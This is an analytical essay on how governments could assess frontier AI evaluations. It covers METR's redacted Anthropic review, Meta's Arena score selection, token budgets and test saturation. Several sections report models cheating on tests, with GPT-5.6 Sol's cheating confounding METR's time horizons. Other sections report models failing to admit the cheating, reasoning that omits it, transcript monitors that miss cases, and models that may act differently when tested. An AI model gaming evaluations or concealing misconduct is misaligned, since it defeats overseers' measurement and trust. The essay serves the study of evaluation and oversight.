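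Outsiders can still examine how METR used the index, question its choice of models, and test how much the result changes under other assumptions, but they cannot check how the hidden evidence led METR to favour "about twice" over the lower estimates. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. A second team with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

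Redaction had been less of a problem in METR's earlier work with developers. In a pilot review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Acceleration is probably harder to be open about, because rivals may learn from evidence of how a company got faster.

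Some people who worry about the speed of AI development would accept Anthropic's reason, since publishing the details could make the race faster. But that reason is a stronger argument against publication than against showing the evidence in confidence to a public body. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has been pressing this distinction, and its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

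Byrne replied the same day, also under the heading *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that commercial sensitivity did not rule out private disclosure to a committee doing essential scrutiny. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians would leak trade secrets. That worry would be a weaker reason to refuse a regulator with secure systems and a legal duty of confidentiality. The regulator would also need a right to the documents, because otherwise Anthropic could still refuse to share them, as it could with the committee.

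### The best of 27

An older case of selective reporting involved no confidential research. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version", as Meta's announcement noted, not to the model that people could download. When the Arena's operators tested the downloadable model, it ranked around 32nd. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters.

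Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the release, and that the rules let developers choose which scores to publish. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta's. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and denied that it was unfair for one developer to submit more models than another.

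Choosing the best score is misleading even if nobody tunes a model for the voters. Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through luck, following a normal distribution. The chance that any one of them scores more than two standard deviations above its true level is about 2.3%. The chance that none of the 27 does so is

0.9772²⁷ ≈ 0.54,

so there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Averaged over many repetitions, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true level.

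| Equally good variants tested | Average advantage from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If luck typically changes a score by 10 points, a developer that tests 27 variants can expect to gain 20 points without improving anything. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. That would matter near the top of a crowded leaderboard, but it would not move a model from 32nd place to second, so most of Maverick's fall presumably came from a real difference between the two versions.

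An independent tester can easily correct for this luck by running the chosen model again on fresh questions or votes. On average, the lucky part of the score then disappears. Readers can also allow for the 27 attempts if they know about them, but if they see only the winning score they can do neither, however much statistics they know.

Both companies published something accurate and left out what readers needed to interpret it, though nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its August figure over less convenient ones. Maverick was public, so anyone could test it and no government had to intervene. But retesting Claude would have revealed very little about how fast Anthropic was developing its next models, so somebody had to see the company's records to find out.

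### What a regulator would have needed

Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came to value these reports after initial scepticism, because the company was disclosing alarming things that it did not have to. In the August edition, for instance, Anthropic reported an eleven-month gap that it had itself found in the coverage of one of its safety filters. A developer also knows its systems best. METR needed the company's researchers to explain what the internal figures meant, and government staff would have needed them too. Those researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, so the cautious public wording may reflect real uncertainty as much as any wish to reassure.

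But Anthropic chose to open its records. It could refuse requests, stop sharing at any point, and decide what the public would see. A developer with something to hide could decline such a review, or allow it only on topics where it expected to do well. This is a good argument for giving some public body the right to demand the evidence. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence from Anthropic.

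The argument for government evaluators is weaker. A small team from METR, a private non-profit, did the work well in eleven weeks. It published a wide range of estimates, disclosed where evidence was missing and contradicted Anthropic on an important point. METR's staff had also spent years measuring what AI agents can do, including the length of the tasks they can complete, and few government departments could match that experience. Since METR tested no unreleased models, its assessment was closer to an audit than to an in-house evaluation carried out by an outsider. A regulator could have learned most of the same things with a right to documents and interviews, and a few people able to analyse them.

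A regulator could also hire METR for the purpose, or give it legal access. Governments already use METR, which works with AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Either step would remove a weakness of the present arrangement. METR took no money from Anthropic, unlike the paid private verifiers envisaged in the FRONTIER Act, but it depends on developers for access and for free use of their models. It therefore has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants to be invited back. METR's criticisms suggest that this has not silenced it, but a legal right of access would reduce the concern.

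Even if the government received METR's full findings, it would still need people who could judge them. Officials would have to decide whether to believe an estimate of 1.9 or 1.4, and whether a developer's forecast justified new restrictions before any dangerous model existed. They could ask METR to explain its reasoning, but if they could not follow the answer, they would depend on METR instead of the developer. That is a strong reason for the government to employ a few experienced analysts, who would not need a laboratory.

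## GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026: why test scores need experienced readers

In June 2026, METR tested a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find out how long a software task it could complete. METR (2026) arrived at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the same runs, and did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

METR calls this measure the 50% time horizon. Skilled people first attempt each task, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. The horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

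GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and METR detected this more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a result of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours.

### How the same runs give 11 hours and 270

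METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours. The constant *a* reflects how well the agent does on one-hour tasks, and *b* how quickly it gets worse each time the length doubles. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) hours. Because *b* sits in the denominator of an exponent, the horizon becomes enormous when the curve is nearly flat.

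Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks without cheating. In 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it solves 40 honestly, passes 35 by cheating and fails 25. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 90% to 40% over four doublings in task length, crossing 50% at about 10 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate falls only to 75%, and the curve must be extrapolated another four doublings to reach 50% at about 256 hours, far beyond the longest task in the test.

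| Treatment of cheating runs | Imaginary model: success on 16-hour tasks | Imaginary model: horizon | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40 of 100 | 10 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 40 of 65 | 34 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 75 of 100 | 256 hours | More than 270 hours |

The highest figures are therefore extrapolations. METR (2026) had said in January that this set of tasks contained relatively few the newest models could not do, and since May METR had warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with it. A few long tasks determined the upper end of the estimate. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of those tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

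None of the three ways to score a run in which the model cheated is clearly correct. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for something the task was not meant to measure. Leaving it out can also skew the results if models cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may reflect the testers' choices.

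METR still had to assess the model's risk, so it looked at other test scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones at software and research tasks. That seems reasonable and is consistent with the standard count of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. But METR relied partly on OpenAI's own results, and independent testing is supposed to reduce the need for that.

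Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. The requirement would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard method, but it would have under either alternative. Even the interval for the standard method includes 24 hours. The legislature could have specified how to treat cheating, but someone would still have had to decide which runs counted as cheating, and OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to dispute the close calls.

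In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's updated test includes tasks that take people far longer. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but evaluators must still decide how to treat a run in which the model broke the rules.

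### How often models cheat, and whether they admit it

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined the problem across several models. AISI counts a model as cheating when it tries to reach the goal through an unintended shortcut that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, which ask the model to break into a simulated system, so cheating meant going beyond the limits of the exercise. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

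The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts. AISI ran each of five models 475 times.

| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

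These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about two and a half to three percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be. Repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the true margins are probably wider. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the details of its training matter more.

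Another language model, the monitor, counted the cheating by reading each transcript, the full record of what the tested model wrote and did, and marking any action it judged to be cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how much it missed, staff ran it on examples of cheating that people had already identified, but this check cannot measure how much cheating both the monitor and people miss. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

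Asking the models about their cheating was no substitute, because they did not reliably acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was little better as evidence. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning at all for 87% of its cheating actions. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

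AISI says its staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. Reading transcripts takes time, and AISI worries that testers may have to skip it if developers release models faster. METR has a similar procedure, in which software and staff flag suspicious runs and several people review them before METR settles the scores. The roughly 1,000 runs of a time-horizon test take a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks and tasks need repair.

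### What else goes into a score

Testers make many of their choices before the first scored run. As part of elicitation, METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks the scaffold that suits it and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An official who compares two institutes' scores for one model may mostly be comparing how much effort each institute put into elicitation.

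Testers must also decide how much computing to allow. They usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the institute raised its cap on narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. These figures are not comparable with those for GPT-5.6 Sol, because AISI used the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter measure than METR's. The trend in horizons across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

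A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because an agent tends to need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. These are often the tasks a government most wants to know about. The model solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only once it had 10 million tokens or more.

But more computing does not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the AISI paper behind many of these findings, compared the computing budgets evaluators typically use with much larger ones.

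| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

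The gains in the first two rows varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems. AISI reports in its shorter account that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tests by about 25%, whereas the software rows in the table suggest almost no benefit from larger budgets. Both can be true, because the table starts from budgets that are already large. An official who saw only one of these figures could misjudge how much computing budgets matter for software.

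A model's score also depends on whether it can try again and whether it is told if its last answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. Which condition is more realistic depends on the harm. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, but a person following a model's advice on a chemical process may not find out until much later, if at all. Choosing between the two conditions therefore requires knowledge of the threat as well as statistics.

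Even the human completion times used to calculate a time horizon are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling rate hardly changed, but plausible systematic errors moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A reader could be fairly confident that progress is fast and still have little idea whether a particular model's horizon is 5 hours or 15.

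The tasks are sometimes faulty. CAISI reported in November 2025 that it had accidentally left the answer to one task where models could find it. It had also run tests with internet access, and some models found published answers online. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve, and learned from a security alert that one model had kept trying to get round the problem. If the model had given up, a careless evaluator might have recorded the failure as a lack of skill.

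Most large tests use automated graders, which can also be wrong. A grader may check only for a particular result, such as whether software passes its tests, and CAISI found models that produced the result without doing the intended work. On one software benchmark, a model gained credit this way on 5 of 498 tasks. That would change its score by only about one percentage point, far less than cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon. CAISI thought successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests. How much these errors matter depends on the weight of the affected tasks, which a reader cannot tell from the cheating rate alone.

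Many of these faults are visible only in the transcripts. AISI staff analysed 6,390 of them for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, many dozens of pages long. They found refusals and broken tools, both of which lower a model's pass rate without showing that it lacks the ability. Reading every transcript, at 15 minutes each, would take one person 40 working weeks. Evaluators therefore use software to choose what to read and then check its choices, which also takes judgement.

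### Can people learn this from documents?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can put into words. Most of us can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but can't explain how. If judging an evaluation is partly a skill of this kind, a regulator can't acquire it by reading reports and will need people who have done evaluations themselves.

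The best-known evidence for tacit knowledge in science comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in the early 1970s studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser invented in Canada. Journals had already published descriptions of it, but no laboratory in the study built a working laser from written accounts alone, or with the help of an intermediary who had not built one. The successful teams had all been in contact with people who had a working laser, and some teams failed despite such contact.

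Collins later studied a measurement, which is closer to what AI evaluators do. Russian physicists had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly. Western laboratories took about twenty years to reproduce the result, and a group in Glasgow succeeded after working alongside the Russians. Poor technique makes the vibrations fade sooner, so an unskilled experimenter gets a low reading and may blame the crystal, much as an unskilled evaluator can get a low score and blame the model.

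However, people who build a laser find out when they have made a mistake, because the laser doesn't work. A badly run test still produces a score, and evaluators often don't find out that it was wrong. This makes experienced readers more valuable, if they exist, but it also makes it harder to become one, because people who rarely discover their errors may gain confidence without gaining skill.

AISI's work on computing budgets suggests that evaluators sometimes discover what to ask about a test score by running tests themselves. AISI explained in March 2026 that extra budget had until recently made little difference, because models soon got stuck, so a low cap had made sense. AISI's staff then reran the tests with more tokens and found that this was no longer true of newer models. A team that had stopped testing in 2024 would have had no reason to doubt the old practice. But because AISI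 published the finding, any official can now ask what budget a test used.

Collins's later research also weakens the claim that only practitioners can judge. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their experiments. In a test reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other specialists tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven could not decide and two chose Collins. Collins calls the ability to talk and reason like specialists in a field, without being able to do their work, interactional expertise. If this is possible in AI evaluation, a regulator could acquire it by sending officials to work alongside staff at METR or AISI for long periods. The officials would still need contact with practitioners, but their department would not need a laboratory.

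AI models have not yet taken over this work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This modestly supports the view that designing a test takes skill that is hard to pass on, although METR's staff may have been biased because they were judging attempts at their own work.

The tacit-knowledge argument would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could give evaluation reports with known faults to experienced testers, to well-read officials who had never run a test, and to officials who had spent a few months with an evaluation team. They could then count how many faults each group found. Without a study like that, the argument rests on analogy and on what evaluators say about their own work.

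### How much AISI has managed to write down

AISI has done more than most organisations to show that outsiders can learn its methods. In 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. In June 2026 it added an Engineering Playbook, which explains how to contain untrusted code, connect to developers' models, control costs and run tests at scale. AISI says organisations can use it as a reference for "building their own AISI".

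Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave up its own software for Inspect after a three-month trial. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and several government bodies use it too. A new regulator therefore doesn't need to spend two years on engineering before it can run a test, which removes much of the cost that once made in-house evaluation look unrealistic for smaller countries.

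AISI's elicitation protocol also puts some judgement into writing. Staff spent two months in 2025 turning their practices into a checklist for researchers, which covers setting a proper baseline, running a pilot, looking for gross failures and reporting negative results. A regulator could use it to question a developer, asking whether the testers tried giving the model better tools and whether they checked if it had run out of tokens. A competent official could ask these questions after a week of study, and a developer that had skipped steps might find them awkward to answer.

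But AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". It treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms, maintained by a working group and a growing "community of practice". Its staff also helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt its tools for containing AI agents, even though the tools and their documentation were public. That help may have been ordinary technical support or a small instance of what Collins saw with the lasers. Either way, all three organisations already had skilled staff, so their success is little evidence of how a ministry with none would manage.

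The playbook is most useful for running a test and least useful for interpreting the result. METR could not have used a checklist to decide which of its three estimates to believe. A government could hire people who can make that kind of judgement, or pay an organisation such as METR to advise it. METR's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good argument for the second option, because it published all three estimates and explained why it trusted none of them. An official with no testing experience could read that page and avoid the worst mistake, which would be to record 11.3 hours as the result without questioning it.

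That works only if the evaluator is candid and free to publish. METR tested the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. As with Anthropic's records, a government could fix this with a legal right to the full results.

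### What a good result cannot prove

Nobody knows how to show by testing that a frontier model is safe, and more experienced staff would not solve that problem. In 2024, UK AISI called the science of testing too young for certification, and it did not exempt tests by governments. Two years later, its researchers were finding that tests run with common computing budgets could miss much of what a model can do.

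When a model fails a dangerous task, the evaluators know only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that token budget. AISI points out that the price of a token keeps falling, so a budget that only a wealthy attacker could afford on the day of the test may be cheap a year later, even if the model hasn't changed.

Rare misconduct is hard to rule out even under ideal conditions. If testers make *n* independent runs and see no harmful act, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 475 clean runs, that limit is roughly 0.6%, and a model with that rate could still commit around 6,000 harmful acts in a million uses. Testers would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million. This calculation holds only if the test resembles real use and the model behaves the same way in both, and a model that recognises tests may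 behave differently.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect such misbehaviour and would report it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR said that ordinary testing before release could not show whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

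This objection applies equally to private and public evaluators, so it gives no reason to prefer METR to a ministry. It does count against having a regulator approve models based on its own tests. People may take a government's approval more seriously than a company's, and a developer whose model later caused harm could point out that the state had approved it. A regulator can avoid much of that danger by using tests to find faults and justify delaying a release, and by asking for other evidence, such as how the developer monitors its models, before agreeing that a model is safe enough.

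## Britain's cyber tests, 2023 to 2026: how quickly a set of tests wears out

Experienced evaluators can learn more from a test score than novices can, but only while the test is hard enough to tell models apart. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and has repeatedly had to build harder tests. Its record can help a government estimate how long a set of tests will last and decide whether it needs permanent staff to build new ones.

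### From chat questions to simulated networks

AISI started by questioning models in a chat window. As the models improved, it moved on to capture-the-flag exercises and then to simulated attacks on whole networks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The capture-the-flag exercises have four levels of difficulty. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year's experience in the field, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years.

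AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, and by late 2025 they completed half. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

Each capture-the-flag exercise tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack on a company may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

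AISI published results for seven models on the two ranges in March 2026. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second a few weeks later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten attempts, whereas *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's first results, reports two. By May, AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both ranges.

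| Test | While it was hard | When models began to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level exercises | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50%, late 2025 |
| Expert-level exercises | No successes before April 2025 | 73%, Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts, Mythos Preview, April 2026; 6 of 10, newer version, May 2026 |
| "Cooling Tower" | No completions up to April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts, newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 |

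With only ten attempts, the difference between two completions and three is too small to show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 is better at hacking. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The results do show that the best models can now sometimes take over a network of this kind unaided. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

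### How a test stops working

The main problem with the capture-the-flag exercises was that they became too easy for the best models. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that these tasks would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on computing power.

A test becomes less informative well before models reach 100%. In the kind of logistic model that METR uses, the information that one task gives about a model's ability is proportional to

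*p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the model's chance of success. That product is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.0475 when it succeeds 95% of the time and 0.0099 at 99%. Evaluators would therefore need about five times as many tasks at 95% as at 50% to measure ability equally precisely, and about 25 times as many at 99%. AISI had only six tasks at the top of its range.

AISI has kept the suite in use partly by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, AISI says, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

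If the answers leak, scores rise even though the models are no more capable. A developer can get much the same effect without the answers by training a model on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR drew many of its tasks from a collection whose descriptions are public, and that several of the medium-length ones were cybersecurity contests. Training a model on similar contests might therefore raise its measured time horizon more than its general ability. This weakness in the test does not show that any developer has exploited it.

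Evaluators can protect their tests by keeping them secret. When METR runs its private tasks on open models, it uses only services that promise to keep no data. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which also makes it harder for developers to train on them. But evaluators make mistakes in their tasks, and outsiders cannot check for them if the tasks are secret.

A test may also stop being useful because the threat has changed. AISI's two ranges have no defenders, and the model starts with access to the network and faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. An undefended network was a reasonable test while models could not get through one. AISI now needs to know how models perform against monitored networks whose defenders respond, and it is building ranges to test this.

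The threat also changes when more people can get hold of capable models. In July 2026 AISI found that a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. A developer cannot monitor or cut off a downloaded copy, so a government has to consider what an attacker could do with one that has no safeguards. AISI used its existing exercises and ranges for this comparison, so tests that no longer separate the best models may still be useful for the models behind them.

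Finally, a test may wear out because people start using models differently. AISI's early chat questions would have become inadequate even if no model had answered them perfectly, because developers gave models tools and let them carry out tasks. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best scaffolds (the software surrounding a model) raised the average success rate on a public software benchmark in late 2024 by almost 40% compared with the best model in a minimal scaffold. Testers who used only a minimal scaffold would have missed that improvement.

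These problems need different repairs, so someone has to work out what has gone wrong before ordering a replacement. Harder tasks deal with saturation, but they won't help for long if the answers leak again. New tasks of the same difficulty can replace leaked ones, but they won't help if the suite is too easy. If people now use models with better tools or more computing power, the evaluators may be able to keep the tasks and update the set-up to match.

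### A two-year contract at the present pace

AISI's estimate of how fast models were improving also went out of date. In November 2025 it calculated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and in December it published that figure, describing it as an upper bound. By February 2026 its internal estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

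AISI published the February estimate in May. The UK government had promised in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that the December report would inform policy decisions. For about three months after AISI's staff revised the eight-month figure, an official who relied on published estimates could still have been using it. Having the testers in government is a modest practical advantage, because officials can ask them directly instead of waiting for the next publication.

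METR has since found a faster pace on its own tasks, which are mostly software work. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached about 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure had been about an hour.

Suppose the hardest task in a suite is *R* times as long as today's time horizon, and the horizon doubles every *d* months. The horizon catches up with the hardest task after

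*d* × log₂ *R* months.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. A suite whose hardest task is 16 times today's horizon therefore lasts four doublings (2⁴ = 16). At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 4 × 3.6 = 14.4 months. Over a two-year procurement, the horizon would double 24/3.6 = 6.7 times and grow about a hundredfold.

| Doubling time | Life of a suite with 16-fold headroom | Growth in the horizon over two years |
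|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, cyber, November 2025) | 32 months | 8-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI, cyber, February 2026) | 19 months | 34-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR, mostly software, November 2026) | 14 months | 102-fold |

If a government ordered a test suite today with tasks 16 times as long as today's horizon and received it in two years, models would have outgrown it almost ten months before delivery. For the suite to have four doublings left on delivery, its tasks would need to be about 1,600 times as long as today's horizon. Since that horizon is 27 hours, one such task would take a person roughly 22 years of full-time work.

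Even a suite ordered for immediate use would be hard to build. A task 16 times as long as 27 hours would take a person 432 hours, or about 11 working weeks. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would take about 13 years of skilled labour, not counting anyone who gave up. AISI has timed people on only a little over a third of its much shorter cyber tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Testers may soon have to stop measuring difficulty by human working time, however well they plan their purchases.

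### How far to trust the extrapolation

The calculation assumes that horizons keep doubling at the same rate, that the tasks in the new suite resemble METR's, and that a suite remains useful until the horizon reaches its longest task. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, so the result could be too high or too low.

AISI's own suite shows how optimistic the last assumption can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability within AISI's token limit. The suite's longest task takes 12 hours, 45 times as long. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, the suite should have lasted almost 26 months from Sonnet's release, or 21 if the best model of the time had twice Sonnet's horizon. But in May 2026, eight months after the release, AISI reported that the latest models were at the limit of what it could measure. The models had improved faster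 than the trend, and the suite had so few long tasks that its measurements became imprecise before the horizon reached the longest one.

METR had a similar experience. It enlarged its suite on 29 January 2026, and on 8 May, 99 days later, it added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Also in March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

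Other evidence suggests that some kinds of test would last longer. METR's new tasks include several that call for judgement, and according to Newsroom America the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so tests that computers can grade may wear out fastest. Evaluators like these tests because they are cheap to run.

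Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of models' benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their models do inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If that gap stayed the same, tests built from messy real work might remain hard for 18 months longer than tidy ones of the same nominal length. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case they would remain hard for even longer.

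A hundredfold increase in task length also doesn't make a model a hundred times as dangerous. But Fithian found that among tasks that take people more than half an hour, difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with each doubling in length. This gives some support to using the measure for today's much longer tasks.

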